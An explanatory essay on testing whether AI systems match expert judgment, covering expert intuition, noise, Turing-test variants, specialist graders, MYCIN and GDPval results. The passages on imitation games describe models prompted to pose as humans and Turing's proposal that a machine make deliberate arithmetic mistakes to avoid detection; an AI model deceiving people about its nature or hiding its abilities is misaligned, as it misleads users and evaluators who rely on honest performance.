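# Whether AI can match expert judgment in every field, and how to test it

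## What expert judgment is and what it means to match it

Expert judgment is a trained practitioner's decision in a case that no written rule settles. Physicians exercise it when a patient's symptoms fit several diseases, editors when they decide whether a manuscript is sound, and managers when they price a company whose future earnings are unknown. Other professional work, such as looking up the tax owed on an income, follows fixed rules, and computers have followed rules of that kind for decades. The newer question is whether general AI systems can match experts in every field at decisions that rules don't settle. These systems are mostly language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and often images and sound, and answer in words or code.

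In 1993 the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter described neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but interviews about particular infants brought out a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on the textbooks of the day would have missed them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), treats the nurses as an example of genuine skill.

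Editors need judgment even when they have written standards. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior people from journalism, law, foreign policy and other fields to write down how they judge whether an AI system's answer to a political question is neutral. Under one of the resulting standards, an answer to a question with a false premise must correct the premise without overcorrecting. An editor who applies this standard still has to decide how much correction is too much.

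### When expert judgment can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they ended up agreeing on when it deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually act on the first plausible plan that comes to mind and are usually right. Kahneman had long studied the errors of confident professionals.

Expert judgment depends on two conditions. The environment must contain regularities, meaning stable relations between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires can learn to read them. Stock traders have less opportunity to develop such judgment, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the price would already reflect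 it. An environment can be regular and still involve luck, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but skill reliably improves their bets.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. He was presumably confident in his intuition, but Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one.

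Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends largely on the task. He thought psychologists had reached contradictory verdicts on experts partly because one group had studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while another had studied fields with stable objects, such as physics. In his account, experts do well when the thing they judge is stable, similar problems recur, problems can be broken into parts and feedback is available. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

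Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in a profession. Goldfarb and colleagues name intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the areas where important tasks may meet the two conditions, while Shanteau put intelligence analysts and judges on his weak list, but they can both be right about different tasks within one job. An AI's result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform across the whole profession. Matching experts is also a small achievement where the experts themselves perform poorly. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

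### Bias, noise and the record of simple formulas

Expert error includes bias, which is the error experts share, and noise, which is the variation among their judgments of the same case. Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is 100 and three underwriters quote 110, 120 and 130. Their average quote is 120, so the bias is 20, and the spread of their quotes around that average is the noise. The mean squared error (467) equals the bias squared (400) plus the variance of the quotes (67). An insurer can measure the noise by giving the same file to several underwriters, even if it doesn't know the right premium, but it needs the right premium to measure the bias.

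Organisations tend to underestimate noise, the variation in expert judgments. Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much they expected, and the median answer was 10%. The real figure can be four to five times that, according to *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article about the book Kahneman and his co-authors wrote.

In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured expert disagreement by sending a tenth of its submitted papers to two independent committees, which did not know about the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees made opposite accept-or-reject recommendations on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers, so random choices at that rate would have produced disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773,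 or about 35%. The reviewers did better than chance, but each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of the disagreements were over close decisions, and allowing for papers that a committee had marked as borderline lowers the rate to 16%. The committees agreed less about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special prominence, with only three in common.

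Such scatter comes partly from consistent differences between judges. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers. Some judges were harsher than others (level noise), and judges also gave different weight to qualities such as novelty or technical advance (pattern noise). Together these differences accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings, while the papers and their journals accounted for 7%. The biases the study could measure, relating to gender and affiliation, explained less than 1%. Most of the papers had only one rating, which makes the effects of papers and judges hard to separate, but the result held among papers with at least two. All the papers had also already impressed somebody enough to be rated, and when the work is uniformly good, differences between judges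 will account for more of the variation.

Noise helps explain one of the oldest findings about experts, that simple statistical formulas often predict more accurately than they do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing such formulas with human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, on outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

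Later reviews confirmed that formulas are more accurate than clinicians on average, though the advantage is modest, and found that clinicians rarely do better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formula was superior in 63 of them, the clinicians were superior in 8, and the two tied in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, likewise found formulas only somewhat more accurate.

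A study that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 suggests that some of the error in expert judgment comes from inconsistency. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted an equation to each clinician that imitated how the clinician weighted the test scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation contained no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's weighting the same way every time, which the clinician failed to do.

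Kahneman and Klein warn against reading this as proof that experts are inept. Formulas outperform experts mainly where cues are weak and consistency matters a lot, and even there they are often wrong. Building a formula also requires a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, confidence that the list of variables is adequate, and conditions that will not soon change. Many expert decisions meet none of these requirements. For those that do meet them, a short equation had already matched clinicians by the 1950s, and an AI system that is as good as an expert may still fall well short of the best that the available information allows.

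### Four meanings of "match"

People who say that a machine matches an expert may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can tell the machine's work from the expert's.
- Informed graders rate the machine's work at least as highly as the expert's.
- The machine agrees with experts about as often as they agree with one another.
- The machine's decisions turn out to be right as often as the expert's.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A skin clinic receives referral letters with photographs for 1,000 patients. A consultant dermatologist marks 100 of the patients as urgent and writes a short reply about each patient to the family doctor. A year later, the records show that 20 of the 1,000 patients had melanoma and that she had marked 16 of them as urgent.

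System A also marks 100 patients as urgent, and 88 of them are on her list. The two differ on 24 patients in 1,000, so they agree on 97.6%, while a second consultant agrees with her on 95%. Other dermatologists cannot tell System A's replies from hers and rate them just as highly. But System A missed 12 patients on her list, all of whom had melanoma. None of the 12 it marked instead had melanoma, and overall it caught 4 of the 20 cancers.

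System B writes curt, oddly worded replies that any dermatologist would recognise as a machine's and mark down. It flags only 40 of the consultant's 100 urgent patients, so agreement drops to 88%. But its urgent list contains 18 of the 20 melanomas, more than hers does. System A would be dangerous to use, even though it matches the consultant in three of the four senses, all of which System B fails.

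*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI judge screens clinical notes for unsafe content. The judge misses five unsafe notes whether such notes are common or rare, and overall agreement is 90% in both cases. But it catches 90% of the unsafe notes when they are common and none when they are rare.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task, on company valuation. The agents received three years of a company's accounts and had to build a full financial model. This requires a discount rate, which converts future earnings into present value and depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. The agents' rankings of companies by discount rate correlated with the professionals' at 0.36 to 0.42. Two professionals' rankings correlated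 with each other at 0.38, so on this measure the agents agreed with analysts about as well as analysts agree with each other. But when the full models were scored for quality from 0 to 100, the best agent got 53.4 and the weakest of 12 senior analysts got 83.8. Another AI model did part of the scoring, though in an audit its marks agreed with the experts' consensus nearly as often as the experts agreed among themselves.

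Only the last of the four meanings concerns whether a judgment is right, and testers often can't check that. Doctors eventually learn whether a patient had melanoma, but whether a paper deserved publication may never be settled. In cases like that, testers have to rely on ratings and agreement.

### Which human is the comparison

Whether an AI matches human judgment also depends on which humans it is compared with. In Lu and colleagues' study, 55 people did the same kind of task as the best agent, Claude Fable 5, from the same materials. Finance students averaged 43.2, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3. The agent scored 53.4, which was above the average student, below 15 of the 18 juniors and far below the seniors. The result also depends on the measure. The overall score gives extra credit for excellent work, but on the share of judgment items that earned at least a pass, the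 agent reached 78%, compared with 59% for the juniors and 89% for the seniors. The agent took about 20 minutes per task, while the human groups' median times ranged from 200 to 273 minutes.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage each system outperforms. This suits its aim of measuring general mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. It would reveal little about expert judgment, because the median adult cannot read a medical scan or value a company, and even the 99th percentile of such a sample might not include a specialist.

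By contrast, *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, sets a high standard. It recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to its tasks and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. An AI system could therefore equal a typical expert and still lose most comparisons. If its attempts had the same average quality and spread as the experts', it would beat the better of two experts only a third of the time, because each of the three attempts is equally likely to be the best.

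Even among specialists of the same rank, the choice of expert can change the result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They agreed so little that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference. A single expert is therefore an unreliable reference, and a report that says only "human experts" omits information readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks at a minimum for the number of people compared and their qualifications, including the field and the education or experience of anyone described as an expert.

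The right comparison depends on its purpose. A patient deciding whether to rely on a machine needs to know how it compares with the doctor they would otherwise see, usually an ordinary practitioner. A hospital deciding whether to send its hardest cases to a machine needs to compare it with the specialist who handles them now. A comparison with the best in the world is relevant to whether a field still needs its leading experts. A system could fall well short of them and still be better than most experts people meet.

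## Tests that ask a judge to pick out the machine

In an identification test, a judge tries to tell which of two hidden sources is a machine and which is a human. If judges can only guess, the machine matches the human in the sense that they cannot tell the machine's work from the human's.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, based the first such test on a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He separately predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a recent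 variant of the game, identifies this prediction as the source of the 70% figure that people often treat as his pass mark. Most modern versions leave out gender and compare a machine pretending to be human with an actual human.

### Versions for specialists

The computer scientist Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, thought that Turing's game mainly tested breadth of everyday knowledge, and proposed a version to test the quality of reasoning in a specialism. The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US National Academies plays against the computer and another judges. The judge doesn't know which player is the computer and can set problems, ask for explanations and discuss theories, as a colleague would. The judge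 and players can use the field's jargon, so that the machine doesn't fail merely for clumsy everyday English. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of members. The computer meets the challenge if the judge cannot reliably tell it from the scientist in at least one of the three fields.

The sociologist Harry Collins ran a similar test on himself. After years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, he could talk fluently about their work, though he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. He calls this fluency "interactional expertise". In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) describe it as the medium of communication in peer review and on review committees, so they claim it is more than the ability to converse well.

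In the test described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist each answered by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which answers were his, and two picked him as the real physicist.

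The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor chose much longer interviews for their bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each question four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece by text message, a total of 24 hours per trial. All the candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Forecasters answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

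The interviews are long, but the rules don't require the judges to be specialists in any field. The panel also has only three judges. If each judge independently had a 70% chance of spotting the computer, it would still fool two or more of them about 22% of the time.

### Results with ordinary judges

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran the best-known modern test in 2025. The judge chats by text with two hidden participants at once and has to decide which one is human, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. Jones and Bergen gave judges five minutes and ran the experiment with two separate groups of people. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a human character, and Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, which did not have those instructions, 21%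 of the time, slightly less often than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, at 23%.

The two researchers published another version in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models passed in 15-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones.

Machines have done less well in other experiments. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot and then had to say which it was. They were right in 68% of all games and in 60% of those against a chatbot. The chatbots often passed as human, but players still did better than chance.

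Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, point out that the studies in which models passed were in English, had American participants and relied on an elaborate prompt written by the researchers. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text for a model to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment in May 2026. Each questioned another participant and the model for as long as they liked. To keep their own skill at writing prompts from affecting the result, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions for playing a human, and added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answers.

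The judges did no better than chance. At the end of the games, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had said in advance that the model would pass if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and by that rule it passed.

But the judges' reasons show that the answers weren't interchangeable. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The judge was right in only two of them, wrong in 15 and undecided in six, because the model had usually written the colloquial answer. A judge who knew this could have done well by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine. Similarly, judges would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time if its conversation had been indistinguishable from a person's. They picked it 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference and took it for a sign of humanity.

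### Why a score near 50% is not proof of a match

Researchers often report that judges "could not distinguish" machine from human work when accuracy did not differ significantly from 50%, but in a small study even judges who do much better than chance can produce that result. Suppose judges make 50 independent identifications and get 27 right, or 54%. The standard error, which measures how much the percentage varies by chance, is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 50, or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 54%, or about 40% to 68%, so the judges could be guessing or could be right two times out of three. If 50 trials had produced the 60% that players achieved against chatbots in the game with 1.5 million players, the interval would have been 46% to 74%. Because that includes 50%, the researchers might have reported that judges could not tell the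 difference.

The Finnish result has the same weakness. Segersven and Henttonen score each judge from −1 to 1, where 0 means chance. The mean score was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97, which for 36 judges gives a 95% interval of about −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided answers count as half right, this interval corresponds to an accuracy between 35% and 68%.

To show that judges are close to guessing, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin within which any difference is too small to matter, say 5 points either side of 50%. The machine passes only if they can rule out both a true accuracy of 45% or lower and one of 55% or higher. A small or noisy study will therefore usually fail to show a match, though it would usually report one under the ordinary rule.

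The number of trials follows from two requirements. With the usual 5% risk of error in each test, the observed accuracy must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. The researchers also want an 80% chance of success when judges truly are guessing. That leaves a 20% chance of failure, or 10% on each side, and a normal distribution has 10% of its area beyond 1.282 standard errors. So the 5-point margin has to cover 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. For a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.25 / n, where n is the number of trials, and so:

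n = 0.25 × 2.927² / 0.05² ≈ 857

With 857 trials and a margin of 5 points either side of 50%, the observed accuracy would have to fall between about 47.8% and 52.2% for judges to count as guessing. If their true accuracy were 52%, the same margin would require about 1,700 trials. A 10-point margin would require only about 215, but judges who were right 59% of the time would then count as guessing.

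These trials have to be independent. Twenty judges who each assess 50 texts don't provide 1,000 independent trials, because a judge with a good or bad rule for spotting the machine uses it repeatedly. An organiser of Feigenbaum's test would struggle to find enough Academy members, and 857 two-hour interviews would take 1,714 hours for the machine alone.

### Specialists as judges

None of the judges in these experiments needed professional knowledge. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which uses both human and AI interrogators, also recruited its human interrogators from an online platform and required native English but no expertise. Some studies use specialist judges, but most are small and ask the judges to identify the author of a finished text without questioning the human or the machine.

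*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. In 17 of them (2,285 participants), the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. In six (916 participants), they concluded that people did. The table gives the results for several groups with relevant professional experience.

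| Material | Judges | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 2 expert poets | 100% |
| Statements by applicants to a physical therapy course | 2 people who rate applicants | 97% and 99% |
| Reports on spinal MRI scans | 5 medical professionals, not all radiologists | 78% |
| Excerpts resembling German theses | 63 university lecturers | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| Phishing-related content | 21 security professionals | 57% |
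| Medical school application essays | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Full-length surgical manuscripts | 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 54% |
| English-to-Arabic translations | 20 university language instructors | 28% of machine translations |

Most of these samples are far too small to show that specialists were guessing. Ramos calculates confidence intervals using the number of judges as the sample size, because one person's judgments aren't independent. This gives an interval of about 33% to 73% for the surgeons' 54%. For the two poets, who were both right, the interval starts at 34%.

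The method is a cautious way to handle averages, but it obscures the most informative result in the table. The two physical therapy raters were right almost every time and nearly always agreed with each other. Their results show that those particular statements were recognisable, though two people can't represent all admissions staff. A claim that nobody can tell the difference is false if one person reliably can, even if the average judge can't. The instructors' 28% on translations also suggests that they noticed something but misinterpreted it.

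Specialists have no obvious advantage over the public. In the same review, 151 online consumers judged 53% of restaurant reviews correctly, and 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of short narratives 66% of the time. In a study of images, people who worked in media or had editing experience did no better than others. With reports on spinal scans, however, readers outside the specialism had more trouble recognising the machine's work. Comparisons between studies are rough because the texts and the AI models differed.

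Judges' expectations also matter. In one experiment Ramos includes, women who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. An expert surgeon may know little about how language models write. Segersven and Henttonen make a similar point about the Finns in their study, whose knowledge of their own language misled them because they had outdated ideas of what a model could do.

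Specialist knowledge helps more when the judge assesses the content of an answer. By 2015 Collins had drifted away from the physicists, so he arranged a second test to find out how much of his expertise had faded. A physicist wrote eight new questions. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work each answered them. The markers scored each answer from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32.

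| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

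The gravitational-wave physicists scored their colleagues 10 points higher than they scored the social scientists. The two social scientist judges with no connection to Collins's work saw no difference between the groups. Two physicists from other specialisms later marked the same answers and separated experts from non-experts only a little better than the two social scientist judges had. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a test with lay judges, or even judges from a neighbouring field, would show little about whether a machine's answers were good.

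### Good judgment that fails and poor judgment that passes

A machine can judge well and still be identifiable as a machine. Turing considered the objection that a computer's highly accurate arithmetic would reveal it, and replied that a computer built for his imitation game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and replies 105,621, which is 100 too low. Feigenbaum saw that a computer that surpassed the best scientists would also be easy to spot, because it would offer correct or promising theories that no human had yet reached. Fast replies reveal a machine too, unless experimenters slow them to human typing speed.

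In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote itself instructions not to try to seem intelligent or helpful and to avoid balanced, analytical argument. The instructions also allowed it to forget details and answer evasively. A physician who worked that way would be a bad physician, which shows how far imitation can depart from good judgment.

Questions about life outside the work can expose a machine too. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers in which a language model could produce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This failure would give a judge reason to doubt that it was a climber, but it wouldn't show whether its advice on a route was sound.

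For reasons like these, some researchers have long thought the test unsuitable as a general goal for AI. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that it had become a burden on the field and belonged in the history books. The psychologist Robert French argued in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that only something with a human's physical and social life could pass, which made the test too centred on humans to measure machine intelligence in general. Turing had already accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that machines might think very differently from people, but said the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass.

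A machine can also pass while judging badly, like System A in the invented skin clinic, so a pass is less reassuring than Turing supposed if the aim is to test expert judgment. Collins's experiments show that people can learn to talk as if they had an ability they lack. Blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind, because blind people live among others who talk about what they see.

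Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, objects that the gravitational-wave test barred mathematical questions, when a single mathematical problem would surely have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans replied in the book that physicists don't use mathematics when they referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

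The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than Collins would. The second test gives Collins some support, since the astronomers scored only two points more than the social scientists who knew his work. But most of its questions called for explanations in words, and a referee may have to find a mistake in a calculation.

### Whether a long interview by specialists closes the gap

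Defenders of identification tests reply that a fluent impostor might pass a short chat but not a long examination by people who know the subject. Turing compared his game to a viva voce, an oral examination that can show whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". French (1990) agreed in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that any machine able to pass would have to be intelligent, although he went on to criticize the test for demanding too much.

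Extra time alone seems to help judges little. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions each, and 15 minutes was not enough for Jones and Bergen's judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared online group discussions among humans with ones generated by language models. They identified the human discussion 61% of the time and did not do significantly better with longer discussions. These judges weren't specialists, and those in the last study could only read the discussions, not ask questions, so the results don't refute the defenders' claim about expert questioning.

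Collins's second test comes closer, because specialists wrote the questions and marked the answers. It partly supports the defenders, because the physicists easily told their colleagues from the astronomers and most of the social scientists. But the physicists gave Collins 25 points, only two fewer than their colleagues' average, even though he couldn't do their work.

One of his answers was also out of date. When asked why a planned detector should be underground, he gave most weight to wind, which causes disturbance by changing the density of the air. When he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they had all got it wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that physicists in the field had changed their minds during the previous decade and now regarded tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the serious problem. The error barely showed in his total score, and he found it only by going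 back through individual answers.

An examiner who can set real problems, as Feigenbaum's rules allow, would do better. A calculation would have exposed Collins, and an untested argument or a false premise might expose a machine that only imitates how experts sound. This works best where the examiner can check the answer. On a question of judgment, such as whether a borderline paper deserves publication, the examiner can only compare the answer with their own opinion, and another good expert might well disagree with that opinion.

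An oral examination also favours people who can explain themselves. The neonatal nurses might have done badly in one, because they could not at first explain how they recognised infections. The physician who predicted typhoid while spreading it might still have impressed his colleagues in such an examination.

Even a perfect examiner would have trouble detecting rare mistakes. In the skin clinic, System A and the consultant made different decisions on only 24 of 1,000 patients. If an examiner asked both about 20 of the 1,000, chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that they would make the same decision on all 20. If an expert is wrong in 5% of cases and a machine in 10%, it takes about 430 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than any interview covers. The examiner could pick harder cases, but would need to know how they turned out, and could then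 count how often each source was right instead of guessing which was the machine.

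## Blinded comparison of finished professional work

In a blinded comparison, graders who know the field rate or rank a machine's work alongside an expert's without knowing who produced which. The machine matches the expert if graders rate its work at least as highly.

### A forerunner in medicine

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It drew on specialists' judgments, published case series and hospital records. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of each prescription.

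A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, which stopped before treatment began. The treatment the patient actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. The researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, then sent them to eight specialists at other institutions, who didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program. These evaluators wrote their own prescription for each case and rated the other ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, giving 800 ratings.

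| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
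| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, though it beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The resident and the student scored lower than most of the specialists, which suggests that the ratings measured skill. But the evaluators rejected nearly half of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Because the evaluators disagreed like this, even an excellent prescriber could not have scored close to 100%.

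The last column instead shows whether the drugs would have worked against the microbe that turned out to be responsible. The hospital's own treatment never failed this test, partly because its physicians prescribed so broadly. They used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of these, one drug or none would have been enough. The evaluators could take such overprescribing into account in their ratings, whereas checking only whether the drugs worked would miss it.

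### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied blinded comparison to a much wider range of work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. To choose them, the researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they selected about five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by their importance, relevance and frequency.

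Experts in these occupations wrote the tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a legal memo, spreadsheet or slide deck. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The published results cover 220 of them, five per occupation, which took an expert nearly seven hours each on average.

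A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work and explains the ranking. This takes over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. If one grader chose a win and the other a tie, their agreement was 50%. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders who each tossed a coin to choose between win and loss would average 50%, so the experts shared some standards but far from all.

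Disagreement between graders moves scores towards 50%. Suppose one piece in each pair is truly better, ties never happen, and every grader has the same chance of picking the better piece. For two graders to agree 71% of the time, that chance must be about 82%, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. A model whose work was worse than the expert's on every task would then still win about 18% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only about 82%. Adding more graders makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Real graders probably disagree mostly about close calls, so the bias should be smaller where the gap in quality is large.

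OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't treat it as a substitute for experts.

### Scores up to late 2026

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first among the seven models in the original study. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

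Later scores are much higher. OpenAI reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table does not identify the graders, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with the 2025 results graded by human experts. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

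Small differences between these scores could be due to chance. If GPT-5.5's score comes from the same 220 tasks, its standard error is about the square root of 0.849 × 0.151 / 220, or 2.4 percentage points. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 82.3%, which is 2.6 points below the standard version, a gap that chance could produce. The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

A separate leaderboard with a similar name, GDPval-AA, ranks models against each other. A model can lead it without matching any expert, because the ranking includes no human work.

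### How ties change the result

The headline figure on GDPval is a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the machine's work better than or equal to the expert's. Suppose that a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45. The same result can be reported in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outright wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Wins among decided comparisons | 40 / 85 | 47% |
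| Ties counted as half a win | (40 + 7.5) / 100 | 47.5% |
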